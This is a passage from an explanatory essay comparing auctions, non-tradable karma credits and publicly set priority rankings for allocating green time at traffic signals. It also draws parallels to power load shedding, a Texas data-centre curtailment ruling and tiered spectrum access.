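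The rule also removes the usual reason to bid less than the crossing is worth. C's bid decides whether C goes, but not what C pays. If C bid 500 cents, it would still pay 80. If C bid 70, it would lose a crossing worth 100 to it that would have cost only 80. If the main road had bid 120, C could have won by bidding 130, but would then have paid 120 for something worth 100. C therefore does best by bidding what the crossing is worth to it. This holds for one bidder in a single auction with known rivals. It weakens when neighbours share a bid or new cars keep arriving, because drivers can then free-ride or understate what crossing is worth to them.

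New arrivals can also make the price too low, because the 80 cents covers only the delay to cars already at the light. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (Rey, Levin and Dixit, 2020) therefore proposes charging each driver the expected cost of the delay to others, including people who have not arrived yet, based on how often cars arrive and how much drivers typically value their time. If C's crossing were likely to hold up two more drivers who would each pay 10 cents to avoid it, the charge would be 100 cents, and C would have no reason to prefer going first.

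A bigger error comes from leaving out people who have no account. The auction counts the bus passengers' loss as zero because nobody bid for them. If each of the 30 had bid 4 cents, the bus would have had 120 cents and beaten C. At 10 cents each, which is what main-road drivers bid, it would have had 300. In practice, "whoever values it most" means whoever values it most among those with an account.

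### A thumb on the scale

Carlino and colleagues saw that a steady stream of well-funded drivers could keep poorer drivers waiting forever. They added *system bids*, in which a system agent multiplies the total bid for some options before the auction picks a winner. One multiplier is the number of seconds a driver has been stalled. Another multiplies bids by 5 for drivers heading into a road with room to spare, which has a similar effect to max-pressure's subtraction of the queue ahead. A third favours drivers whose departure would free up a full road. Multiplying would leave an option with no bids at zero, so the agent first adds 1 cent to any option it supports.

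With only the waiting multiplier applied, and the pedestrian taking part like anyone else, C scores 101 × 20 = 2,020 points, the main road 81 × 10 = 810, the pedestrian 1 × 90 = 90 and the bus 1 × 30 = 30. C still wins, but it would pay about 40 cents instead of 80, because the rule divides the runner-up's score by C's multiplier, and C has waited twice as long as the main road. The pedestrian would have to wait almost 34 minutes to reach C's present score. The multiplier does prevent an endless wait, but it helps someone who bids nothing only after a very long time.

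### Four simulated cities

Carlino and colleagues tested this on street maps of Austin, Baton Rouge, San Francisco and Seattle. In each city, 10,000 drivers set off every hour for three hours, travelling between random points with random budgets of 0 to 500 cents. The researchers used three different sets of 30,000 drivers per city and, within each set, changed only the rule at the junctions.

The most important comparison is between the auction and a rule called *Equal*, in which every car always bids the same amount. Because Equal counts cars and ignores money, the comparison separates the effect of bidding from the effect of counting cars. The table gives the average trip time in seconds.

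| City | Arrival order | Equal | Auction | Equal with system bids | Auction with system bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 4,846 | 4,805 | 4,647 | 4,696 | 4,337 |
| Baton Rouge | 1,599 | 1,752 | 1,821 | 1,240 | 1,236 |
| San Francisco | 1,883 | 1,878 | 1,596 | 1,593 | 1,573 |
| Seattle | 4,713 | 2,926 | 2,666 | 3,599 | 3,488 |

In Seattle, the auction cut the average trip by 2,047 seconds, or about 34 minutes. Equal, which counts cars and charges nobody, cut it by 1,787 seconds, 87% as much. In Baton Rouge, the plain auction made trips 14% longer than arrival order did. San Francisco is the strongest case for charging drivers, since the auction saved nearly five minutes there and Equal saved almost nothing. But Equal with system bids saved just as much as the auction.

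The system bids shortened auction trips by about a third in Baton Rouge but lengthened them by about a third in Seattle. Carlino and colleagues tuned the multipliers by hand, and they ask for more trials before anyone draws strong conclusions.

Supporters of bidding prefer a measure that weights each driver's trip time by the driver's starting budget. On that measure the plain auction beat Equal by 8% in Austin, 15% in Seattle and 17% in San Francisco, and lost by 2% in Baton Rouge. These results are the best evidence in the simulations for serving the highest bidder.

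The case for serving the highest bidder is weaker than it looks, because most of the improvement under the auction has little to do with giving priority to people with more to spend. If larger budgets bought much shorter trips, the budget-weighted average trip time would be well below the plain average. It was only 6% lower in Seattle, 5% in Austin, 3% in San Francisco and 1% in Baton Rouge. The rest of the gain came from shorter trips for drivers in general, whatever their budgets. It is not obvious why sorting cars by budgets drawn at random would shorten the average trip.

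### An auction against a lottery

Levin and Boyles offer an explanation in *Intersection auctions and reservation-based control in dynamic traffic assignment*. They ran an auction on the Sioux Falls network, a small test map that traffic researchers often use. Each driver bid a value of time based on the distribution of incomes, and the highest bidder among the cars at the front went first. They then replaced every bid with a random number and ran the same traffic again. In both versions drivers could settle on new routes in response to delays, whereas Carlino and colleagues' drivers changed routes only when a road was full.

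The auction reduced congestion compared with arrival order, and the lottery did about as well. Levin and Boyles conclude that the benefit came from the randomness of the bids. Arrival order does not account for queue length, so queues build up on the busiest roads, and shuffling the order spreads them more evenly. Delay at the junctions rose, but congestion fell by more. Drivers with a high value of time got little or no benefit from the auction.

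The case for bidding is that it moves time from people who value it less to people who value it more, but on this network the auction charged for priority and hardly delivered it. This may be because only the cars at the front could bid, so a driver in a hurry couldn't pay for priority when stuck behind someone who wasn't in a hurry. Carlino and colleagues let drivers further back add their bids to that of the car ahead, which might help. Sioux Falls is also one small network, and a well-designed auction on a larger one could do better. Still, anyone who reports that an auction shortened the average trip should show that it did better than drawing lots.

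### Money and urgency

A bid depends on how much the wait matters to the bidder and how much the money matters. Suppose C's driver is in the same hurry as each driver on the main road, but a cent matters a tenth as much to C's driver as to them. C's driver will bid 100 cents where each of them bids 10. The auction then makes eight people wait for one who is in no more of a hurry, and this counts as a gain of 20 cents.

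The most serious objection to the whole approach is that an auction may serve rich drivers rather than those in a hurry, and the simulations cannot settle it. Carlino and colleagues drew budgets at random, while Levin and Boyles based bids on income. Neither gave drivers separate values for income and urgency, so neither could check how often the auction served drivers in a hurry and how often it served rich ones. Weighting trip time by budget cannot answer the question, because it assumes that a rich driver's time is worth more.

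One reply from supporters is to subsidise people with little money through system bids. The pedestrian's 34 minutes suggests that the waiting multiplier is too weak for anyone who bids nothing. Stronger subsidies would help, but they work by cancelling the effect of people's bids. With the full set of system bids, the gap between the budget-weighted and plain averages shrank to between 0 and 3% in all four cities. Carlino and colleagues report that outside Austin the subsidies helped low bidders so much that their results were nearly indistinguishable from those of high bidders. High bidders in such an auction still pay, but they get little advantage for their money.

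Vasirani and Ossowski answer the objection in a footnote, arguing that rich drivers would pay much more than poor ones towards maintaining and extending the roads. That is true, but whether it answers the objection depends on what the operator does with the money. Road maintenance does little for the person on foot. Sharing the money equally would be fairer, but C's 80 cents divided among the 40 people at the junction comes to 2 cents each, and the main-road drivers had valued their lost time at 10 cents. A worse problem in the long run is that a city that earns money from scarce green time has less reason to reduce the scarcity.

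Lin and Jabari make a similar complaint, arguing that auctions enrich the operator at the travellers' expense and can widen the gap between rich and poor, because value of time rises with wealth. In their alternative, the controller compares its planned order with a new one and has the drivers who would gain time compensate those who would lose it. If the main road was due to go first, any payment between 80 and 100 cents leaves both sides better off by their own reckoning. At 90 cents, C's driver is 10 cents ahead, and each main-road driver receives 11.25 cents for a wait that cost 10.

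This is a much better answer to the wealth objection than either of the others. A low-paid driver who isn't in a hurry would earn a little on the way home. In Lin and Jabari's simulations, most users did better than under the other mechanisms tested. But paying people who lose gives them a reason to overstate what their time is worth, and the bus passengers and the pedestrian, who would have waited either way, still get nothing. The same low-paid drivers would also do most of the waiting, day after day. Whether the payment makes that acceptable is a question about fairness that can't be settled by arithmetic.

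Rich or poor, a driver will bid more on the day of a flight than on a day of errands, so comparing one driver's bids reveals which trips matter more to that person. When drivers bid money, however, differences between their bids also reflect differences in wealth. Carlino and colleagues suggest giving each driver a fixed allowance of credits to bid instead, which would preserve the information about each driver's priorities and remove much of the effect of wealth.

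### From the simulator to the street

Every auction described here ran in a simulator. Santos and colleagues wrote that such systems are "still far from ready for being deployed in the real-world", although they consider the technology itself nearly ready. The closest thing drivers can already pay for is a toll lane, which offers a faster stretch of road at a posted price but does not affect the order in which cars cross a junction.

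The newest design, in Roocroft and Rinaldi's *Metering traffic flows for perimeter control through auction-based signalling using connected vehicles* (2025), is also a simulation. Traffic-signal phases bid against each other in second-price auctions, and bids rise as drivers grow impatient. The main purpose is to limit how many cars enter a crowded district. Once cars from one approach have used up their quota for a five-minute period, their movements drop out of the auction until the next period.

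In the test, with a limit of 250 cars an hour, the auction let in 365 on average and a conventional fixed-time method let in 608. Roocroft and Rinaldi's explanation shows that the auction came closer to the limit because of its quota, which counts the cars, while the conventional method only shortens the green light. An engineer could add the same quota to a signal that takes no bids.

The law is a further obstacle, as Santos and colleagues found for Spain. Spanish law treats roads as public property that everyone may use, and one person's use must not shut out others. An auction with a reserve price breaks this rule, because someone who will not pay can never cross. The team's remedy is to let drivers through free once they have waited a certain time. Engineers add the same kind of limit to total-delay controllers, so little of the basic protection comes from the auction itself.

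They also want a maximum price, because the reserve price in Vasirani and Ossowski's network can rise without limit when there is no other route. A junction that reached the maximum would temporarily stop taking reservations. Everybody would then wait, and bids would no longer help to identify urgent trips when the junction was most crowded. Ambulances would cross first and for free, and the operator could give discounts for full cars or disabled drivers. The managers would keep records of bids and crossings, usually for five years, for auditors to check. The team thinks an auctioned junction could be lawful with those changes, though Spain would first have to amend its traffic code to recognise intersection managers.

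### Where auctions are routine

Grid operators and governments have used auctions to allocate electricity and radio spectrum for decades. In many countries, power companies offer electricity for each hour of the following day, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers that will meet demand without overloading the lines. The US Federal Communications Commission has auctioned spectrum licences since 1994, and many other governments also auction them.

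The bidders in spectrum auctions are mostly companies with specialists and time to prepare. A licence lasts for years and can be worth billions, so a careful bid is worth the effort. The bid mainly reflects what the company expects to earn from its customers, who can make phone calls without bidding themselves. The wealth objection is much stronger against a junction auction, where travellers would bid directly, many times in one trip, for a few cents at a time and with no other seller to turn to.

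Even in these industries, operators set bidding aside when people's basic needs are at stake. A grid operator that has to cut power to some districts usually rotates the cuts and spares hospitals, without asking households what they would pay. Spectrum regulators reserve frequencies for aircraft and emergency services. Grid operators pay some large factories to use less power when supplies are short, which is close to what Lin and Jabari propose for drivers. But a factory signs up in advance and knows what an hour of lost production costs, while a driver at a red light would have to rely on a wallet agent's guess at what the driver's time is worth.

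## The case for equal credits

Supporters of equal credits agree with the auctioneers that people should have to give something up to claim priority, but they object to using money for this. They would give everyone the same kind of credit, forbid anyone to buy or sell it, and let people earn more only by giving way. A rich driver and a poor driver at a red light would then both have to choose whether to spend credits now or save them for a day when waiting would hurt more.

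Most of the work on this idea comes from a group around the control engineer Ezzat Elokda, first at ETH Zurich and later at KTH in Stockholm, so nearly all the evidence below comes from the scheme's own designers. They call the credits *karma*, after the idea in Indian religions that what people do now affects what happens to them later.

### How karma works

*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic version. Two users from a large population meet and want the same thing, such as the right to cross a junction first. Each has a whole number of credits, which the other can't see, and submits a sealed bid between zero and that number. The higher bidder wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

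The winner then pays the bid. Under a rule called *pay bid to peer*, the credits go to the loser. Under *pay bid to society*, they go into a common pool, which the system shares among all users, including winners. Either way, the total number of credits stays the same, so the scheme can run indefinitely without anyone issuing new ones.

Three quantities determine how much a user should bid. *Urgency* (u) is what it costs the user to wait this time. It changes from meeting to meeting, and only the user knows it. The *balance* (k) limits the bid. The *discount factor* (α), between 0 and 1, works as it does in reinforcement learning, so each later meeting counts α times as much as the one before. With α at 0.98, a wait fifty meetings from now counts a little over a third as much as a wait today. The user chooses the bid that minimises

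expected cost = u × chance of losing + α × expected cost from the next meeting onwards

A higher bid makes the first part smaller. It tends to make the second part larger, because a winner has fewer credits left.

Suppose Ana and Ben meet at the same junction every morning. Each starts with 10 credits, and they pay each other directly. The burden of waiting is 1 on an ordinary day and 10 on an urgent one.

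| Meeting | Ana's urgency | Ben's urgency | Ana bids | Ben bids | Goes first | Ana's balance after | Ben's balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 6 | Ben | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Ana | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 0 | Ana | 9 | 11 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 7 | Ben | 16 | 4 |

The total burden of waiting is 13, the lowest possible, because the less urgent driver waits whenever their urgency differs. Strict turn-taking would have brought the total to 22, whichever driver had the first turn. Each driver goes first twice. Ana bears 11 of the 13, but she ends with four times as many credits as Ben, so she will probably go first the next time they are both in a hurry.

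Ben could have exaggerated at the second meeting by bidding all 4 of his credits. He would have gone first, but after the third meeting he would have had 6 credits instead of 11. At the fourth he could only have matched Ana's bid of 6, and a coin toss would have decided who went first. He would have avoided one wait but faced an even chance of another that was ten times as bad for him.

### Saving for the airport

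Elokda and colleagues predict behaviour with a *stationary Nash equilibrium*. This is a bidding rule that nobody gains by abandoning while everyone else follows it, and under which the distribution of balances across the population stays the same. They proved that at least one exists for any average balance, but they leave open whether there is only one and whether real users would reach it.

They computed an equilibrium for users whose urgency is usually 1 and occasionally 10. The users often know a day ahead that an urgent trip is coming, such as a drive to the airport. In equilibrium, users bid sparingly but bid more when a trip is urgent. Users short of credits bid nothing the day before an urgent trip, to save what they have for it.

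The team then simulated 200 users who each had 1,000 meetings. Karma was nearly as efficient as an imaginary controller that knows everyone's urgency and always serves the more urgent user. Karma also shared access far more evenly.

Karma is not a truthful mechanism, because the urgency behind a bid of 6 depends on whether the user has 7 credits or 40. The paper argues that it doesn't have to be truthful, as long as urgent users usually outbid the others. That requires users to care about the future. If nobody does, everyone bids all their credits, and under peer payment a single user ends up with all of them while access among the rest is decided at random. The common pool prevents this concentration of credits, and it did better than peer payment at every discount factor tested, though the difference was small among far-sighted users.

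*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example that shows when saving a token is better than using it. A fast lane has room for half the drivers on each of two days, and each driver has one token to use on either day. Ordinary and urgent days are equally likely. The worst case for saving is when everybody else saves their token too, because a driver who saves then has only an even chance of a place on the second day. That chance is worth a quarter of the ordinary and urgent values added together, while using the token on an ordinary first day brings the full ordinary value. Saving is therefore better whenever an urgent day is worth more than three times as much as an ordinary one.

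### Who gets the credits

In these models, each user bids individually. A traffic signal would have to add up the bids for each possible green light, as Carlino and colleagues' auction did with money bids.

Suppose the operator gives credits to drivers. C's driver, in the turning lane, has five left and bids them all, while each of the eight drivers on the main road bids one. A wins by 8 to 5, although C won the money auction by 100 cents to 80. C's driver no longer benefits from having more money, but spent credits on earlier trips and so cannot show how urgent this one is. With nine saved, C would have won. The bus has only its driver's credits, and the pedestrian has none.

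Now suppose the operator gives credits to people, and every bus passenger bids one. B wins with 30. If the system shares those 30 credits among the 40 people at the junction, each bus passenger loses a quarter of a credit overall and everyone else, including the pedestrian, gains three-quarters.

Nobody's urgency changed between the two cases. The bus won because the operator gave the credits to different people, and that decision settles much of what the bidding was supposed to settle. Supporters of minimising delay face a similar choice between vehicle delay and person delay. Giving credits to vehicles would also let wealth influence the outcome again. In China, rules that limit driving by number plate led wealthy people to buy extra cars, and if credits went to vehicles, a household with three cars would collect three shares.

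An operator can also make the shares unequal on purpose. The 2025 paper gives each user a weight, called an *access right*, that sets the user's share of the pool. Elokda and colleagues suggest that emergency caregivers might have a larger access right.

They treat equal shares as the normal case because nobody can measure one person's urgency against another's. They judge an allocation by *Nash welfare*, which multiplies people's long-run gains together instead of adding them up. If Ben starts to describe every wait as ten times worse than before, the product becomes ten times larger for every possible allocation, so their ranking stays the same and he gains nothing. If the gains were added, he would go first much more often. The group proved that, under certain conditions, karma has an equilibrium that maximises Nash welfare.

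### Credits against tolls at rush hour

*CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) describes the most developed application, a morning commute through a bottleneck. The operator keeps one lane free of queues and lets them form in the other. Commuters choose when to leave and how many credits to bid for the fast lane. In every 15-minute interval the highest bidders get in, up to the lane's capacity. They give up the credits they bid, and at the end of the day the system shares these credits equally.

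The team simulated 9,000 commuters and a fast lane with a fifth of the road's capacity. Each commuter's time mattered six times as much on one day in five. Compared with no scheme, credits cut the average queuing delay by about 20%, from 37.5 minutes to about 30, and the average cost of travel by about 30%. That cost includes arriving early or late and gives urgent days more weight. The best possible toll on the fast lane did almost exactly as well.

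Credits and tolls differed in who benefited. In a second simulation, a fifth of the commuters were well off and valued their time six times as highly as the rest did, every day. Under the toll, they took the whole fast lane, and everyone else queued for as long as they would have without a toll. Under credits, both groups used the fast lane in proportion to their numbers and had the same average delay.

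The toll does badly in this comparison partly because the operator keeps the revenue. If the operator shared it equally among commuters, the poorer 80% would queue as before but receive some money, so they would be better off than without the toll.

Elokda and colleagues also proved that, regardless of income, every type of commuter does better in the long run with credits than with no scheme if everyone wants to arrive at the same time. This is because the slow lane is never worse for anyone than the original queue, and everyone gets into the fast lane some of the time. The toll does not guarantee this. In a simulation of four types with the same average value of time, commuters whose urgency never varied did not use the tolled lane at all.

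A variant called CARMA+ gives more credits to people who travel at the edges of the rush hour, up to four times as many as to those in the middle. It cut queuing delay by a further 36% compared with the toll. But the toll applied only to the fast lane, while CARMA+ also changed when people used the slow one. An operator could try using toll revenue to pay people to travel early or late.

CARMA's designers compare it with tradable credits only qualitatively. Under tradable schemes, everyone receives travel permits and can sell them. These schemes can be as efficient as karma and bring the operator no revenue, but wealthy people can buy more permits. Banning sales prevents that, but it also disadvantages some of the people it is meant to protect, because low-paid commuters who would rather have cash than a quick journey can't make that exchange. Lin and Jabari's payments between drivers would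 allow it.

### Four hundred players

People may not bid the way the equilibrium predicts, so Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to play in groups of 20 for 50 rounds. Each player started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. In every round the software paired players at random, privately told each player how urgent the round was for them, and gave them ten seconds to bid. Winners scored points equal to their urgency, and the points determined their pay.

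In half of the groups, urgency was 5 half the time and 1 otherwise. In the others, it was 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Average urgency was 3 in both cases, so a coin toss would do equally well in either. Half of the groups of each kind could bid any amount, and the other half could bid only nothing or half their balance.

Karma beat the coin toss in 19 of the 20 groups, but the median gain was only 5% where urgent rounds were common and 9% where they were rare. In the first version, urgency was 5 half the time, so three pairs in four included at least one urgent player. Always serving the more urgent player would have earned an average of 4 points a round instead of the coin toss's 3, a gain of 33%. Where urgent rounds were rare, the possible gain was 50%. In both versions, the median gain was less than a fifth of what was possible.

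Players' main mistake was bidding too much in rounds that didn't matter. The worst-scoring tenth bid about the same whether a round was urgent or not. But players whose bids were within one credit of the equilibrium bid on average did almost as well as the theory allows, and most of those three credits away still gained. In one version, 28 graduate students from a game theory class had a median gain of 37%, against 13% for the online players.

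When the researchers ranked the players by their gains and compared each rank with the same rank under random allocation, the top nine-tenths came out ahead. The bottom tenth did worse, but it consisted largely of people who had stopped playing, for whom the software bid zero. At a real junction, people who ignore the scheme would be in the same position.

The experiment is good evidence that untrained people can use credits to signal urgency, but that they do it badly. It can't show that credits would improve on a modern traffic signal. It compared credits only with chance and turn-taking, and each contest was between two people, so there were no queues to count.

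### Chargers, power and food

Credits suit resources that the same people need repeatedly. Elokda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Electric Vehicle Charging with Karma*, apply them to charging stations that can't charge every car at once. They expect money auctions to be unwelcome in places such as an office car park. Drivers pay a fixed price for electricity and bid karma for each hour of charging. The highest bidders charge for that hour, and the system shares the karma it collects from them among all users, including those who aren't there. Drivers lose out only if the battery isn't ready when they need to leave, and how much they lose depends on how urgent the trip is. In simulation, users did better on average than when the station served cars in order of arrival or departure.

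The 2025 paper compares giving each city resident one karma account for everything with giving them separate accounts for transport and energy. In theory a joint account leaves everyone at least as well off, because nobody has to trade one resource for the other. For example, a household that shifted its electricity use away from the evening peak could spend the credits it earned on a faster commute. But the paper cautions that poorer families might accept colder homes to get to work faster and harm their health.

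Food banks in the United States run the real system closest to karma. They bid "shares" for donated food and spend them when they win, and the system redistributes the shares every day according to how many clients each food bank serves. Participation rose and donations moved more freely. But food banks, like the phone companies in spectrum auctions, bid as part of their work.

### Objections

The CARMA paper readily admits that bidding would be hard to introduce and less intuitive than existing policies. In the experiment, players who could only bid nothing or half their balance did no worse than those who could bid freely. Elokda and colleagues therefore suggest that a person could decide whether to bid and leave the amount to a bot. This is much easier to imagine at a traffic light, although the traveller would still have to tell the bot which trips are urgent.

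Occasional users are harder to accommodate. Sharing credits with absent users, as in the charging scheme, helps residents who rarely travel, since they build up a balance between trips, but it doesn't help visitors without an account. In CARMA's model, people outside the scheme are commuters with no credits, who always take the slow lane. A junction has no slow lane, so visitors would depend on a limit on red time, as they would under an auction.

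People who rarely need to bid cause the opposite problem by accumulating credits. In one CARMA simulation, 2% of commuters wanted to travel before the rush began. They never had to spend credits on the fast lane, and without a limit they would eventually have collected all the credits in the system. Capping balances at three times the average solved this with almost no effect on congestion. Patient users can also build up an advantage over impatient ones, so the original karma paper proposes a tax of 0.005 times the square of the balance. Someone with 10 credits would pay half a credit, and someone with 40 would pay 8.

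The models also assume that each person has one account. With a common pool, anyone who opened three accounts would receive three shares, even if two of the accounts never made a trip. Peer payment is much less vulnerable to this, because after the starting allowance an account earns credits only by giving way to somebody. But the common pool works better with short-sighted users, so the operator has to choose between the two advantages or check identities.

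The most serious objection to equal credits is that they underserve people whose needs are always greater. In one simulation, ordinary users had urgent needs 10% of the time, and a tenth of the population had them half the time. The needier group won only 44% of their contests, while the ordinary users won 51%. An all-knowing controller would have let the needier group win 68%. Elokda and colleagues regard the result as a strength, because a scheme that gave these users more would also reward anyone who always claimed to be in a hurry. They add that an operator can choose to give some users a larger share.

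That reply is fair but incomplete, because the system cannot distinguish a home nurse with urgent calls all day from a driver who always leaves too late. Before the nurse can get more credits, someone with the authority to grant them has to decide that the nurse's trips matter more.

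## The case for a publicly set order of priority

Supporters of this proposal argue that if someone has to decide that a home nurse's trips matter more than other people's, a public body should do it openly, in advance, and for everyone in the same position. The infrastructure agent would then only have to apply the published ranking.

Under this approach, the agent treats a request as evidence of where the sender falls in the ranking. A message from an ambulance counts because it shows that an ambulance on a call is approaching, and one from a bus counts because it shows that the bus is four minutes behind schedule. If the driver in the turning lane reports being in a hurry or offers 100 cents, nothing changes, because neither private hurry nor money affects the ranking.

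Supporters give two main reasons. First, society has no shared preference among the four claimants at the light, so whoever chooses will impose a choice on somebody, and a public authority can at least be held accountable for it. Second, it is much easier in practice to check that a vehicle is a bus running late than to check how much its passengers mind waiting. Ordinary travellers also need no account, credits or wallet agent.

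### Emergency vehicles and buses

Traffic engineers have ranked vehicles at traffic signals for decades. Preemption interrupts a signal's normal timing for an emergency vehicle, and transit signal priority keeps a light green longer or turns it green sooner for a bus or tram. Both rest on the idea that some vehicles' time is worth more than others', as Iio, Zhang and Quadrifoglio (2019) point out in *Bid-Based Priority Signal Control in a Connected Environment*. Buses and trams qualify because they usually carry more people than cars.

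In preemption, a transmitter on the ambulance alerts the signal. The controller ends any conflicting green, runs the usual yellow and all-red, and holds a green for the ambulance until it has passed. The signal then returns to its normal plan, which can take several cycles. Several vehicles may send requests at once, so the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the US national standard for signs and signals, recommends an order: trains, boats (at drawbridges), fire engines and ambulances, police cars, light rail, and then buses. The order reflects how hard a vehicle is to stop as well as how important it is, which helps explain why a freight train comes before an ambulance.

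Transit signal priority works within the normal cycle. Suppose a controller may extend a green by up to 10 seconds. If a bus will arrive 6 seconds after the green was due to end, the controller holds the green. If it will arrive 25 seconds after, the controller instead shortens the crossing road's green so that the bus's next green starts earlier. Either way, the crossing road keeps its minimum green and pedestrians keep enough time to cross.

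Buses lose a lot of time at signals because they often meet a red light after stopping for passengers, according to *Traffic Signal Priority*, guidance from SSATP, an African transport policy programme. The US Department of Transportation's summary *Transit Signal Priority* lists gains from some American projects. School buses in Georgia made over 40% fewer stops at equipped signals, and their travel time fell by more than 13%. In Salt Lake City, engineers used logged messages between buses and signals to retime 30 intersections, and running times became up to 3% more reliable. None of these figures covers the delay to other road users.

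In Utah, punctuality and travel time also improved as buses requested a green light closer to when they needed it. This is probably because a bus that sends its request early may still have to stop for passengers, and the signal then holds the green while the bus is at the stop.

Most operators attach conditions to priority. NACTO, an association of North American city transport officials, recommends conditional priority to keep buses on schedule and evenly spaced. An early bus gains little from a green light, and hurrying it can leave passengers behind and bring it too close to the bus in front. Operators can also require a minimum number of passengers, or refuse new requests for a set time after granting one, so that the crossing road gets back its lost green time.

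Unconditional priority delays other road users more. Al Asif and colleagues describe a max-pressure controller, designed by Xu and colleagues, that considers only the phases that would let a bus go whenever one is waiting. This reduces the amount of car traffic the network can handle without queues growing, and it works only where buses have their own lanes. Conditions on priority and better planning can limit the delay. *Robust Integrated Priority and Speed Control based on Hierarchical Stochastic Optimization* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines signal priority with control of the bus's speed, partly because countdown timers and pedestrian signals leave little room for sudden changes. In simulation, buses became more punctual and car delay rose by 0.8% to 5.2%, depending on traffic.

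Two buses on crossing roads may both qualify for signal priority. According to Christofa's *Traffic Signal Optimization with Transit Priority* (2012), no real-time signal system at the time dealt with this effectively, and none explicitly accounted for how many passengers each bus carried. Suppose one bus is 2 minutes late with 30 people on board and the other is 8 minutes late with 12. The emptier bus goes first if lateness takes priority, and the fuller one if passenger numbers do. Letting the fuller bus go saves more person delay, but people further along the other route wait even longer at their stops. A controller such as Ahmed and colleagues' OCC-MP, which weights queues by passengers, settles such conflicts without a separate rule, but only by always favouring the fuller queue.

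An agency may also want different priorities at different times. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, Adam (2026) trained a signal controller that receives the state of the traffic and a weight for how much to favour buses over general traffic. Staff can change the weight while the signal is running, without retraining the controller. Limits on green time apply throughout. This would let a public body set the priorities and leave the second-by-second timing to the agent.

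### The late bus gets the green

In the running example, a ranking that puts late buses above cars gives the 20-second green to B. Nobody has to count the passengers, and C's 100 cents has no effect. An ambulance in the turning lane would go before the bus, even if it carried three people and the bus carried thirty.

Minimising person delay would also choose the bus, but the two rules would give different results if the bus were late and had only 2 passengers. Giving it the green would then delay other travellers by 200 person-seconds, while sending the main road first would delay those waiting by only 80. Adding a passenger threshold to a ranking based only on lateness would avoid that result.

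The ranking also soon leaves choices undecided. If the bus were on time, it would lose its priority, and the signal would have to choose among eight cars, one car and a pedestrian. A city could rank people on foot above cars, and NACTO's guide asks designers to count the time that people outside vehicles spend waiting. However, a ranking by type of vehicle cannot decide between the two groups of cars. In practice the signal then uses its ordinary timing, so most cities with a public ranking use it on top of a method that reduces total delay.

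### Who loses power first

Grid operators face a harsher choice, because in a severe shortage they have to cut off some customers to keep the whole system from collapsing. The operator usually tells each local utility how much demand to drop, and the utility switches off its feeders in turn. Each feeder is a line that serves roughly one neighbourhood, and the utility spares those that supply sites on its list of critical customers.

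Software can apply the same list. *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (2024) sets out a program that chooses what share of demand to cut at each point on the network. It tries to keep the total small, subject to the limits of the lines, where

total cut = sum of (share cut at each point × demand at that point)

The operator can cap the share of a critical load that the program may cut. If the cap for a hospital is zero, the program cannot cut the hospital's power, however much that would help elsewhere.

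Texas recently added a category at the other end of the list. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires data centres and other large, non-critical customers on the main Texas grid to accept power cuts when the operator, ERCOT, has to disconnect customers, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

The first big test came in July 2026, over a planned 260-megawatt AI data centre that would draw power directly from an existing wind farm of about the same size. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved the plan with conditions, according to the law firm White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. In an emergency, the data centre must shed its entire load within 30 minutes of an order from ERCOT, without payment. If necessary, a physical breaker will disconnect it, according to Utility Dive. It also may not join the programmes that pay other customers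 to use less power.

The developers objected that a neighbouring data centre already had the same duty, so the two would have to cut 525.5 megawatts behind a wind farm that can produce only 265.5. The commission answered that if only one shut down, the other would use up the wind power that the grid needed. The developers also argued that sudden shutdowns would damage servers and lose data, but the commission held that they had accepted this risk in exchange for a faster grid connection.

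In an auction, the developers could have backed their claim about damage with money. Under the Texas rules, the claim made almost no difference because the state had already decided that such customers should be disconnected early. The developers won only one change, a requirement that ERCOT give 60 minutes' notice when practicable.

### Who may transmit

Radio offers the most complete example of software applying a published ranking. The Citizens Broadband Radio Service covers US frequencies from 3,550 to 3,700 megahertz. The Federal Communications Commission's rules, published in eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service*, rank users in three tiers. Incumbents, mainly federal radar (including the Navy's) and some satellite ground stations, come first. Companies with a priority licence come next, and anyone else with approved equipment may use what is left. An infrastructure agent called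 a *spectrum access system* assigns the frequencies.

Before a transmitter sends anything, it has to register and report its location, antenna height, serial number and the tier it is claiming. The access system checks that the equipment has a valid identification number and updates its copy of the licence records at least once a day. A claim to the middle tier therefore works only if a licence backs it, which is what supporters mean by treating a request as evidence.

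Coastal sensors monitor for radar signals. Within 300 seconds of receiving notice that a federal system is active in an area, the access system must confirm that it has moved the affected transmitters to another frequency or suspended them. A transmitter must stop or change frequency within 60 seconds of being instructed to do so.

Each priority licence covers a 10-megahertz channel in one county for ten years. A county can have at most seven licences, and one company can hold at most four. This leaves at least 80 of the band's 150 megahertz open to the bottom tier when no incumbent needs them. Bottom-tier users may also transmit on a licensed channel wherever the licence holder isn't using it. If a licence holder's transmitter has no contact with the access system for seven days, the system stops reserving the area around it. The priority rules therefore leave little capacity unused when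 a licence holder is absent.

The ranking does not protect bottom-tier users from one another. It leaves them to cooperate, much as it leaves A and C to the signal's ordinary timing. The software also adapts more slowly than it might seem. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Secondary Coexistence in a Real-World CBRS Deployment* (2024) notes that the access system does not share the band dynamically, because it recalculates the combined interference every time it assigns channels to new users.

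Money also matters, because the Commission auctions licences when applicants compete for them. But the public authority decides what bidders can buy. Even the highest bidder cannot get priority over a Navy radar or buy every channel in a county.

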